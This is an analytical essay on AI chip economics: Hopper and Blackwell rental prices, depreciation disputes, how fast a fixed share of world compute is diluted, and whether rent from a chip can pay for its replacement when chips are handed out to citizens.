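Hopper rents rose although Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips shipped in volume, which almost nobody had expected. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was selling Blackwells at the time, said that once they were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people in 2025 asked why anyone needed a price index for something that would only get cheaper.

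Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made a more careful forecast in *AI Chip Lifespans*. Nvidia itself had by then argued that old chips pass from training to less demanding work and always find buyers. In response, Kshirsagar set out what would have to be true for resale prices to justify depreciation over five or six years.

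1. There must be enough buyers. Kshirsagar doubted it, because Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre hardware a year and the buyers of old chips are a far smaller market. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and expertise. The firms that have these are mostly the ones trying to sell.
2. New chips must not arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones. He compared Tesla's price cuts, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 per cent of their value a year. A new generation of chips works like a price cut, since it offers more calculation for the money.
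3. Rents must show healthy demand. He argued that at $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, customers were paying little more than the running cost, so that owners were in effect giving the hardware away.

The third point was doubtful even when he made it. An A100 rented for $1.35 an hour and cost about 40 cents an hour to run, which left its owner 95 cents. He was right on the first point that buyers and sellers were largely the same firms, but he drew the wrong conclusion. When demand grew, those firms kept their old chips and added more. His argument also relied on Blackwell chips being about 25 times as efficient as older ones, whereas his earlier post, Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, says they run models four to five times as fast as an H100. An advantage of 25 times in ordinary work would have driven the H100 out of the market within months of Blackwell's arrival.

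His second condition has held up better. Old chips kept their price in 2026 because buyers wanted more compute than all the new chips could supply. The argument about gluts describes what happens when that shortage ends, and there was a small example of this in November.

### The glut of November 2026

In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives the details. An executive at one company that runs AI models for customers said that rents on multi-year leases for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, head of Featherless AI, had just leased Blackwell chips for up to 20 per cent less than the October average. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 fell 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. At one event for trading GPU contracts,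 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 per cent to buy.

SpaceX, which had begun renting out AI chips on a large scale, cut its asking price for Blackwells from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Even the lower price is well above what most trackers report for these chips. SemiAnalysis saw a slight recovery by the end of the month. Nearly all of these figures are for Blackwells, so we can't tell from them how far H100 and A100 rents have fallen, if they have.

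One cause was the US Commerce Department's decision on 16 November to bar Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Operators in South-East Asia then began selling chips they had already installed. Inside China, where the chips were already scarce, the rule raised prices. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, puts the price of a server with eight B300s at about $3 million there, against $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. In China, the price of the same server rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 22 million a year later, even though the hardware was older.

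The shortage also raised the value of older chips in China. One reseller with no B300s to sell or rent offered the H200, H100 and A100 as the best alternatives. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an H100 server on sale in September for 3.4 million yuan, though SMM warns that a single quote proves little. That is 40 months of rent at the highest rate SMM found for such a server. A buyer at that price either expects to use the server for well over three years or fears being unable to rent one.

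These price swings are a problem for a programme that hands out chips. Recipients who need money will tend to sell at the same time, perhaps soon after they receive the hardware. If enough of them do, they will create a glut and get much less than the price the programme's planners looked up. Export rules could also stop recipients from selling to the buyers who would pay the most.

### The quarrel over company accounts

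The investors' dispute over accounting depreciation depends on the same evidence. A company that assumes a $40,000 chip will last eight years instead of four cuts its yearly charge from $10,000 to $5,000, which raises its reported profits. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of stretching these lives to inflate their earnings. *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate* (Shaffer, 2026) quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to the National Law Review, his estimate assumes that chips last two to three years, while the companies' schedules run from four to six.

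The companies don't agree with each other either. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026), Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, and took a $920 million charge. Meta lengthened its assumed life to five and a half years, while Microsoft and Alphabet stayed at six, according to Compute Law Blog. In response to Burry, Nvidia said its customers' schedules reflect how long the chips actually stay in use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps even old hardware productive for longer.

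Rental prices in 2026 support the companies' depreciation schedules. Andreessen Horowitz found that every GPU it tracked rented for 9 to 143 per cent more than it would have if rents had declined in a straight line over six years. But a shortage can produce that result even if the schedule is not sensible, and Rajgopal cautions that old chips in working order do not prove that the accounts are right or that the investment is profitable. For citizens, the dispute matters mainly as a source of evidence, because the assumptions in Microsoft's accounts do not change what their chip will fetch.

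### How much of the claim survives

The V100 fully fits the claim. It lost practically all its resale value, mostly before Nvidia withdrew software support in 2025. With 16 gigabytes of memory, it can hold only small models by itself. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* recalls a 1990s saying about Intel's Andy Grove and Microsoft's Bill Gates, "what Andy giveth, Bill taketh away", meaning that more demanding software used up each gain in hardware. Larger AI models have outgrown the V100 in much the same way. Even so, this took six years, and Cao and colleagues still got useful work out of chips that cost less than a restaurant dinner for two, which shows that a chip can lose almost all its resale value long before it stops being useful.

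The A100 has lost as much value as claimed, but more slowly. The 40-gigabyte version lost more than four-fifths of its price in just under six years, and its rental price fell by about two-thirds in five. An owner who expected it to last three years would have retired it in 2023, when it had several profitable years left.

In April 2026, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.40 an hour, about a fifth less than three years earlier, when SemiAnalysis' contract series begins. If rents had kept falling at the earlier pace of 21 per cent a year, the April price would have been about $1.50, which suggests that the 2026 shortage added the other 90 cents, or more than a third of the rent. This estimate is crude, because a shortage had also raised the starting price in 2023. Some of the fall between 2023 and 2025 came from that shortage easing rather than from the chip's ageing. Measured from a year without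 a shortage, the underlying decline would be slower, and the 2026 shortage would account for less of the April rent.

A planner who wants a number could therefore assume that rents fall by about a fifth each year in an ordinary market, and treat years like 2026 as lucky exceptions. A shortage helps citizens less than it seems to, because it raises what their old chips earn or sell for but also the price of the new chips they need to replace them. Nebius increased its rent for the B300 by 21 per cent on the same day that it increased the H100's by 17 per cent.

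## How growth in the world's compute shrinks a fixed share

The high rents of 2026 do nothing to stop dilution, which depends on how much hardware other people add.

### The share formula

Suppose a group of citizens receives a share s₀ of the world's compute and buys nothing afterwards. After T years its compute share is

s(T) = s₀ × a(T) / G^T

Here a(T) is the fraction of the group's chips that still work after T years, and G is the factor by which the world's working stock grows each year. If the world's stock starts at W, the group starts with s₀ × W and has s₀ × a(T) × W left after T years. By then the world has W × G^T. Dividing the group's stock by the world's gives the formula. W cancels out, so the share depends on how fast the world's stock grows and not on its starting size.

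Chip failures hardly matter at recent growth rates. Even the failure rate of 9 per cent a year suggested by Meta's training run removes only a quarter of the chips in three years, while a world stock that triples every year becomes 27 times as large. Setting a(T) to 1, which assumes that no chips fail, therefore introduces little error.

### How fast the stock has grown

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Its researchers estimated each maker's sales, mainly from financial documents, converted them into H100-equivalents and fitted a constant growth rate to the quarterly totals. The 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year covers only the uncertainty of the fitted trend. Errors in the sales estimates or a change in the trend could put the true figure outside it.

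The fitted growth rate is for sales, but dilution depends on growth in the total stock. If sales grow by a steady factor for several years, the stock grows at about the same rate, because recent purchases then make up most of it.

More recent estimates are somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, three times the figure a year before. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for the H100. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips show up in its sales.

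If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow from 20 million to about 53 million by the end of 2026, or 2.7 times its current size. The yearly growth factor will then fall towards 2.5.

### What is left of a distribution

The largest possible distribution would give citizens every AI chip in existence. If the world's compute then grew by a factor of 3.3 each year, they would hold 30 per cent of it after one year, 9 per cent after two and 2.8 per cent after three. Across Epoch's interval for the growth rate, the three-year figure ranges from 1.5 to 5.1 per cent, and at a factor of 2.5 a year it is 6.4 per cent. The example assumes that the companies that lost their chips would keep buying at the same pace, which they might not do if they expected to lose the new chips too.

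A more modest programme might distribute a tenth of the world's compute. The table shows what percentage of the world total the recipients would still hold if none of their chips failed.

| Years later | Growth 3.3 times a year | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
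| 10 | under 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The bottom figure in the 3.3 column is a calculation, not a forecast. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply the stock of compute by about 150,000. Even if chips kept doing 40 per cent more work per watt each year, running them all would take more than ten times the electricity the world now generates. The three-year figures don't imply such implausible electricity use, and the shares they show are already too small for an effective strike. A ruler who loses 0.64 per cent of the world's compute can drop the least useful 0.64 per cent of the work, so the strikers' leverage probably falls faster than their share.

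Making the programme bigger delays the decline only briefly. Doubling the starting share delays it by the time the world's stock takes to double, which is seven months if the stock grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and nine months if it grows by a factor of 2.5. At the slower rate, a planner who wanted citizens to hold 10 per cent after three years would have to hand out more than one and a half times as many chips as exist at the start.

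If the citizens face one particular rival, that rival's compute may be a better comparison than the world total. A tenth of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI was then using 1.7 million for all its research, training and service to customers, so the citizens would have started out ahead. But OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its compute in each of the previous two years. After one more year of that growth, the citizens would have about 30 per cent as much compute as OpenAI, and after two years about 7 per cent.

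Single buildings have grown about as fast. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. A cooperative that matched the largest site in August 2024 and added no hardware would have had about a quarter of the largest site's capacity ten months later.

### More chips and better chips

The world's stock of compute grows because companies buy more chips and because each new chip is faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in the leading systems, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so total performance doubled about every nine months.

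Epoch AI's sales figures for the whole market show a larger share of growth coming from better chips. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold per quarter rose only 20 per cent, from about 2.25 million to 2.7 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, quarterly sales nearly tripled, from 1.4 million to 3.9 million. Nvidia was moving from the H100 to Blackwell that year, and Google was phasing out one of its smaller chips, so the period probably overstates how much of the growth normally comes from better chips.

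An owner who replaces each old chip with a new one keeps up with the improvement in chips but not with the growth in their number. If the world's compute grew in the same way as the leading supercomputers, that owner would keep 24 per cent of the original share after three years, compared with 6 per cent for an owner who replaced nothing. To keep the whole share, the owner would need four times as many chips as at the start, all of them new.

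### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

For people who want to run models, memory is the most important thing that peak speed doesn't measure. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each piece of text, and the reading often takes longer than the calculation. Epoch AI counts the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export rules, as only 0.15 of an H100, although the H20 has more memory.

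A share of the world's compute also doesn't reflect networking. Training a large model takes thousands of chips joined by very fast links, so ten thousand H100s in ten thousand homes are far less useful for training than ten thousand in one data center, even though both count as the same share.

The H100-equivalent also doesn't account for electricity use. Based on the rated power in the same figures, A100s need about 1.3 kilowatts to supply one H100-equivalent, while the newer B300 needs less than 0.6. Citizens with old chips could therefore hold the same measured share as a company with new ones but pay more than twice as much to power it.

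Some of these omissions lead the usual measure to understate the value of old hardware. An A100 has 0.32 of an H100's peak arithmetic, yet in late 2025 it rented for 64 per cent as much ($1.35 an hour against $2.10). But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. Over that year, a fixed holding would have kept 38 per cent of its share by the usual measure, but only 22 per cent of its share of the capacity to run agents. Agent capacity is probably the more relevant measure if the concern is machines doing the work of clerks and police.

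### Why most of the world's chips are young

Rapid growth also keeps the average chip young. If purchases grow by a factor G each year and nobody scraps anything, the fraction of chips bought in the last two years is 1 − 1/G². At 50 per cent growth a year, that is 56 per cent. If owners scrap every chip at the age of six, the oldest ones drop out of the count and the fraction becomes

(1 − 1/1.5²) / (1 − 1/1.5⁶) = 61 per cent

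In this example, about six in ten chips are two years old or younger, even though every chip lasts six years, so a data centre full of new hardware is poor evidence that chips have short lifespans. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips in that age group provide at least 84 per cent of the total compute.

A generation of chips can lose almost all its share of compute while most of its capacity still works. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Volta chips, the V100 generation, supplied over 60 per cent of all working Nvidia compute in early 2021 and 2 per cent at the end of 2024. They lost only about a quarter of their capacity over that period, a figure Epoch inferred from an assumed average life of five years, while total Nvidia compute grew 22-fold. The share formula gives the same result (0.62 × 0.74 / 22 = 2.1 per cent).

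In this analysis, Nvidia compute grew 2.3 times a year from 2019. The figure is lower than 3.3 partly because the analysis starts earlier and ends before the Blackwell chips arrived. It is also based on known clusters that account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and Epoch used the company's revenue to scale them up to a total. Changing the assumed average chip life from five years to three or nine left the growth rate at 2.3. On that trend, the older generations drop below half of the total about four years after they come out.

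### What would slow the dilution

Growth this fast has to slow at some point, and limits on funding may slow it. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. This spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Their spending has been growing about 70 per cent a year, and a dollar has bought about 30 per cent more compute each year. Together, these trends multiply the amount of compute added by 2.2 each year, so any slowdown in spending would bring the rate down further.

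Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth in compute. AI developers once needed to rent only small amounts of compute. To expand now, they need new data centres and more chip factories, and companies may hesitate to commit to these so far in advance.

A group's share from a one-time distribution would still shrink quickly if growth slowed moderately. If companies had frozen their spending at the 2025 level, better chips would still make each year's additions 30 per cent larger than the previous year's, and additions in 2025 were already two-thirds of the stock. A group with a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would hold 5.4 per cent a year later and about 0.26 per cent after ten years. These shares are lower than those in the table's 1.3 column, which assumes that the whole stock, not only the yearly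 additions, grows by 30 per cent a year from the first year.

If chips also stopped improving, so that the world added the same 13 million H100-equivalents every year, the group's 10 per cent share would still fall to 1.3 per cent in a decade. It would fall to about 2.4 per cent instead if companies scrapped their chips after six years and the citizens kept theirs running for ten.

A shortage of electricity has a similar effect. If the power available for new chips stopped growing, the amount of compute added each year could still rise by about 40 per cent a year, because new chips' computation per watt improves at that rate. A data centre at its power limit would also replace its old chips with new ones, while the citizens' chips stayed as they were.

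Chip supply was tight in 2026 but still expanding quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom's third-quarter shipments alone equaled a tenth of all the compute sold through the end of 2025.

A distribution would keep half its share for ten years only if the world's stock grew by no more than 7 per cent a year, since 1.07 to the tenth power is about 2. To keep a tenth of its share, the limit is 26 per cent a year. Growth of 7 per cent from the stock at the end of 2025 would add 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the first year, about a tenth of what the world added in 2025. An investment crash could hold growth that low for a year or two, but keeping it there for a decade would probably take an enforced limit on the world's compute. The plan would then rely on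 a government strong enough to impose that limit, which seems at odds with its aim of restraining governments.

### The same arithmetic in orbit

A study of satellites contains a close relative of the share formula. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, considers computers in orbit, where replacing hardware is expensive, and measures their output against the best hardware of the day. Relative to that frontier, a machine's compute after t years is its original compute multiplied by

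e^(−(λ + g)t)

Here λ is the yearly rate of permanent failure and g is the rate at which the frontier's performance per watt improves. The rates add because failure and improvement each reduce what remains of the share by a constant proportion. If chips fail at a steady rate, so that a(T) = e^(−λT), the share formula takes the same form, with g = ln G.

Turyshev's version defines g differently, allowing for better chips but not for more of them. An improvement of 40 per cent a year gives g = 0.34, whereas a world stock growing 2.5-fold a year gives g = 0.92. The lower figure suits a satellite operator, who wants to know how much more the same solar panels could do with new chips, but it would badly understate how fast citizens lose bargaining power.

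Turyshev also adds up the relative compute over the machine's life, which for a life of T years gives

(1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)) / (λ + g)

If 3 per cent of chips fail each year and performance per watt improves by 40 per cent a year, five years of service are worth about 2.3 years at the frontier. The same calculation gives the total weight of a citizens' holding if growth in the world's compute (g = 0.92) replaces the improvement in performance per watt. However long the chips stay in service, that total is no more than the starting share held for about 13 months. Eliminating chip failures would add less than two weeks.

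Turyshev concludes that the satellites' operators should keep each spacecraft and replace its computing cartridges on a schedule. On a four-year cycle, this takes a tenth of the cargo needed to replace the whole spacecraft.

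## Whether a chip can pay for its replacement

The satellite operators in Turyshev's study replace their hardware on a schedule because they have a budget for it. A citizen with one chip may have only the rent it earns to pay for a replacement. Whether that rent is enough depends on what the citizen wants to keep.

### Three goals of rising cost

The cheapest goal is to keep the chip running. Running it nonstop at 40 cents an hour costs about $3,500 a year.

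It costs more to replace the chip's capacity, that is, to buy the same amount of useful work when the chip dies or stops being worth running. If calculations per dollar keep improving by 30 per cent a year, work that takes $40,000 of hardware today will take about $8,300 in six years. The owner would then need only about a fifth of a new chip, but chips are sold whole, so several owners would have to pool their money to buy one.

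The new chip may also need a new building. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, Blackwell racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. An eight-chip A100 machine draws 6.5 kilowatts and is air-cooled. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the weight of a 72-chip Blackwell rack at nearly 4,000 pounds. Owners who can't house such a rack will buy smaller or older machines.

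By far the most expensive goal is to keep a compute share, because the owner then has to match everyone else's growth.

Investors use the term *maintenance spending* for what a business must spend to maintain its current position. Rajgopal traces the idea to a 1986 letter by the investor Warren Buffett. Buffett calculated an owner's earnings as reported profit, plus depreciation and similar charges, minus what the business must spend to keep its sales volume and competitive position. He admitted that this last amount can only be estimated, and it can exceed the depreciation charge.

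Whether a citizen's chip can pay for its replacement depends on the citizen's goal. A family that wants its model to keep working does not have to compete with other chip buyers, so it can spend most of the rent the chip earns. Citizens who want to be able to strike have to compete with every other buyer.

### What sets the price of a chip

A buyer pays for the rent a chip will bring in, so the price should be

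P = (R₁ − C₁)/(1 + r) + (R₂ − C₂)/(1 + r)² + … + (R_N − C_N)/(1 + r)^N + S/(1 + r)^N

R₁ is the rent in the first year, C₁ is that year's running cost, and so on up to year N, when the owner sells the chip for S. The discount rate r is the yearly return the buyer could get from an equally risky investment. Dividing by 1 + r once for each year of waiting makes later money count for less.

Competition among buyers pushes the price towards this sum. If chips cost less than that, more people would buy them, which would raise the price and, once the new chips were running, lower the rents. If chips cost more, buyers would hold off. A typical buyer can therefore expect to recover only the price plus a return of r.

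Suppose a chip lasts two years, has no resale value, and earns $14,300 in rent after running costs in the first year and $8,470 in the second. To a buyer who wants 10 per cent a year, those sums are worth $13,000 and $7,000 today, so the chip sells for $20,000. An owner who spends the rent as it comes in has nothing left after two years to buy a replacement. If the owner instead saves it all, and earns 10 per cent on the first year's rent, they have $24,200, which is enough to buy another $20,000 chip and have $4,200 left to spend.

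Most of the rent from a chip makes up for the value the chip loses as it depreciates, even if the citizen who owns it received it as a gift. A citizen who treats that part of the rent as income, rather than saving it for a replacement, is spending the value of the chip itself.

### An H100 bought in 2023

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, calculated what an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 earned its owner. The chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It was busy 70 per cent of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, and cost 40 cents to run for each of those hours.

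At the hourly rents of the time, the chip cleared about $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. For years four to six, Zeoli assumes a rent of $2.35 an hour, which gives about $12,000 a year. The six-year total is $101,000, half of it from the first two years. The buyer recovered the $40,000 after about 17 months.

Zeoli charges the 40 cents only for busy hours, although most of a data centre's costs continue while a chip is idle. Counting those costs for idle hours too would lower the result by about $1,000 a year. On the other hand, $2.35 is the price of a one-year contract, and a contract customer pays for every hour, used or not. The biggest uncertainty is whether rents will stay at $2.35 until 2029. They were $1.70 as recently as October 2025.

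This owner could easily have replaced the chip's capacity by setting aside $8,300, or 8 per cent of the earnings. A new $40,000 chip would have taken 40 per cent. The best time to save is early, when the chip earns most. Zeoli recommends that companies write off chips by the sum-of-years-digits method, which charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. An owner who used the same schedule to save for the $40,000 chip would put away $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the last.

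### A late buyer and a household

Few people will repeat the 2023 buyer's first year, when the H100 was scarce and rents were high. The table therefore adds a late buyer and a household, who both start in late 2026 under less favourable conditions. The late buyer's rent begins at $2.35 and falls by a fifth each year, the usual decline suggested by past prices, and the chip is again busy 70 per cent of the time. The household gets 20 per cent less rent because it is less reliable, rents the chip out only a quarter of the time, and switches it off otherwise.

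| Net of running costs | Bought in 2023 | Late buyer | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $32,500 | $12,000 | $3,200 |
| Year 2 | $17,800 | $9,100 | $2,400 |
| Year 3 | $14,700 | $6,800 | $1,800 |
| Year 4 | $12,000 | $4,900 | $1,200 |
| Year 5 | $12,000 | $3,400 | $800 |
| Year 6 | $12,000 | $2,300 | $500 |
| Total | $101,000 | $38,400 | $9,900 |

A late buyer who paid $40,000 would not earn it back in six years unless contracts filled every hour, which would raise total income to about $55,000. But nobody has to pay that much for a four-year-old design. By the pricing equation, a buyer who wants a return of 15 per cent a year should pay about $27,000 for the late buyer's income. Cao and colleagues found a used H100 for $18,500, and a share of the server and network might add $8,000, so the equation's price is close to the market price, though partly by luck.

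If hardware for a given amount of work costs $27,000 now, a replacement that does the same work should cost about $5,600 in six years. The late buyer can cover that by saving 15 per cent of the earnings. The household has to save 57 per cent, and if it spends the first two years' rent, the remaining four years bring in only $4,300, which is less than the price of the replacement.

The assumption that a household rents out its chip for a quarter of the hours is a guess, but there is good reason to expect low use. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs and so competes with households, warns that a single consumer GPU rarely gets steady bookings because it competes with data-centre fleets and thousands of other listings. Professional operators have trouble with idle hours too. Hashrate Index reports that small GPU clouds often quote gross margins of 55 to 65 per cent, counting only power and maintenance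 as costs, but make a loss after depreciation and interest.

Timing matters as much as reliability. Early H100 owners could rent out their chips for $4.70 an hour or more and could expect to recover the purchase price in under 18 months, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, published in 2024 after rents had collapsed. By mid-2024 some people were paying $50,000 for a used H100, according to Hashrate Index. If such a buyer rented out the chip every hour for three years at the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' one-year contract prices, they would clear about $48,000, and that much only because rents recovered in 2026.

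### The condition for a constant share

Keeping a compute share is easiest to analyse in money. If a group's hardware grows in value as fast as the world's, and everyone pays similar prices, the group keeps its share. The condition is

r − c + m = g

All four terms are yearly rates. The net return r is the rent minus both running costs and the fall in the hardware's price, divided by the hardware's value. In a competitive market, r should be close to the discount rate in the pricing equation, so the two share a letter. The owners spend c on other things and bring in m from outside sources such as wages, taxes, loans or share sales, both as fractions of the hardware's value. The growth rate of the world stock's value is g.

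Investment by the biggest buyers gives a rough estimate of g. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested about $410 billion in 2025. By October 2026 they planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion that year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). At $725 billion, investment would grow by 77 per cent. Zeoli gives a lower figure for 2025, $380 billion, which would make the growth faster. When investment grows at a steady rate and chips lose value at a steady rate, the value of the stock grows as fast as investment, so g is about 0.77. The estimate is rough because some of the money goes on buildings. In the third quarter, Google spent about 35 per cent of its technical investment on data centres and the rest on servers and networking.

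If chips lose 23 per cent of their value a year, in line with the improvement in calculations per dollar, a group that wants to keep its share must make up that 23 per cent and add 77 per cent. It must therefore buy new hardware every year worth as much as everything it already has. An H100 bought in 2023 earned $32,500 in its best year, but at this rate its owner would have needed $40,000 to keep the same share. By Buffett's definition, an owner with that aim would have had negative earnings in the most profitable year on record.

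The table assumes that a group spends nothing, reinvests everything at the same return, and faces growth of 77 per cent.

| Net return per year | Share left after three years | Outside money needed per $100 of hardware, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (late buyer who paid $27,000) | 27% | $62 |
| 23% (a vendor's calculator) | 33% | $54 |
| 48% (2023 buyer) | 58% | $29 |

The 23 per cent figure is the default result of an investment calculator from Hydra Host, which sells GPU services. It assumes that investors borrow 70 per cent of the money and rent out their chips 93 per cent of the time.

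The hardware's own earnings can't sustain growth this fast. If all owners reinvested all their rent and nobody added money from elsewhere, the stock's growth rate, g, would equal the return, r. The world's stock is growing by 77 per cent because outside money is paying for it. When that money stops, g will fall towards the ordinary return, and a group that reinvests everything will be able to hold its share. The size of that share will depend on how long the boom lasted.

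### Claims that chips pay for themselves in a year

At these rates of growth and decay, an owner needs a year's net rent to equal the price of the hardware. Several people say AI hardware earns this much.

Three Bank of Italy economists, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), make the most careful case in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They estimate that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs $4.5 million to install, including land, building, power and cooling, and $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack. At those rents, it would repay the investment in five to nine months. The economists estimate about a year, to allow for idle time, overheads, failures and the discounts in long contracts.

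The quoted rents are the weak point. They come to between $10.50 and $16 per chip per hour, but Silicon Data put the rent for the B200, a similar chip, at just under $5 in January 2026. At $5, the rack repays its cost in 18 months if it is always rented and in 27 months if it is rented 70 per cent of the time.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia told an audience in Berlin that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion and brings in about $40 billion a year, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. Even with no running costs, an owner would earn back 80 per cent of the price each year, which is very profitable but less than it takes to keep a constant share of compute. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, claimed that buyers recover their money in less than a year. If he's right, SpaceX could maintain its share using rental income alone. Both men gain when people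 believe that chips are a good investment. Hydra Host's calculator shows a payback period of 14 months, but at the monthly cash flow it lists, investors would need 31 months to recover their down payment.

Contracts give stronger evidence than forecasts do that old chips keep earning. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, and it rebooked a batch of H100s at 95 per cent of the original price when their first contract ended. Tom's Hardware attributes these deals partly to buildings that can't power or cool newer chips. CoreWeave's own chief executive announced both deals.

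All this is strong evidence that a chip can earn the cost of its successor. It is weaker evidence that citizens could keep up with the market, because high returns attract buyers, who push up the price of chips. By October 2026, used B200s were selling for 158 per cent of their original price, so people who already owned one had done very well. But for someone buying at that price, a chip that used to repay its cost in a year would take 19 months.

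### Where the rivals' money comes from

Suppose a cooperative and a company each own $100 million of chips, earn a net 20 per cent and reinvest all of it. After a year the cooperative has $120 million of chips. The company also sells $57 million of new shares and bonds and spends the money on chips, so it has $177 million. The cooperative's part of their combined hardware has fallen from 50 per cent to about 40, even though it reinvested everything it earned. Selling shares dilutes the company's existing shareholders, but the company itself ends up with a larger part of the compute.

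In 2026 the largest buyers were raising outside money as well as spending the profits of their other businesses. The four companies had $62 billion of cash left after investment over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, puts their combined shortfall at $45 billion and reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Musk said that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable.

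Citizens have no advertising business to draw on. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that even for the companies, rapid replacement limits the cash that can go to investors, however fast revenue grows. Citizens who wanted to keep their share would likewise have to choose between taking a dividend and keeping their bargaining power.

The money for AI spending could also run out. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* describes slowing sales in the advertising and retail businesses that support the spending, and Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results. Forecasters still expect spending to rise in 2027, though. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion, and Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers could spend as much as $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech,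 utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

At $1 trillion, investment would grow by 38 per cent instead of 77. The value of the stock would still grow by about 55 per cent, more than the 2023 buyer's 48 per cent return, because 2027 purchases would be so large compared with the existing stock.

### The bill for each adult

A country may be able to afford what an individual can't. For Americans to match a tenth of the $725 billion that the four companies invest, they would need $72.5 billion. Divided among the United States' some 267 million adults, the cost is about $270 each for 2026, or 74 cents a day.

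If the citizens already owned a tenth of the companies' hardware, rent would cover part of the bill for new purchases. With a net return of 15 per cent and a price decline of 23 per cent, the hardware would earn 38 per cent of its value each year, after running costs. The year's purchases would cost as much as the hardware is worth, so rent would cover 38 per cent of the bill and leave about $170 per adult. If half the adults couldn't pay, the other half would owe $340 each.

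The payment covers one year, and the full bill rises to about $375 per adult if the companies invest $1 trillion in 2027. If their investment kept growing by 77 per cent a year, the bill would reach about $1,500 per adult in 2029. Citizens couldn't afford that growth for long, but it would strain the companies too, because they would then be investing $4 trillion a year, more than 3 per cent of the world's present output.

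The four companies' investment excludes SpaceX, Oracle, China and everyone else, so a tenth of it is less than a tenth of the world's investment. SpaceX alone planned to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

### Who can borrow, and on what terms

Borrowing could spread the bill over several years, but lenders treat a household very differently from Amazon.

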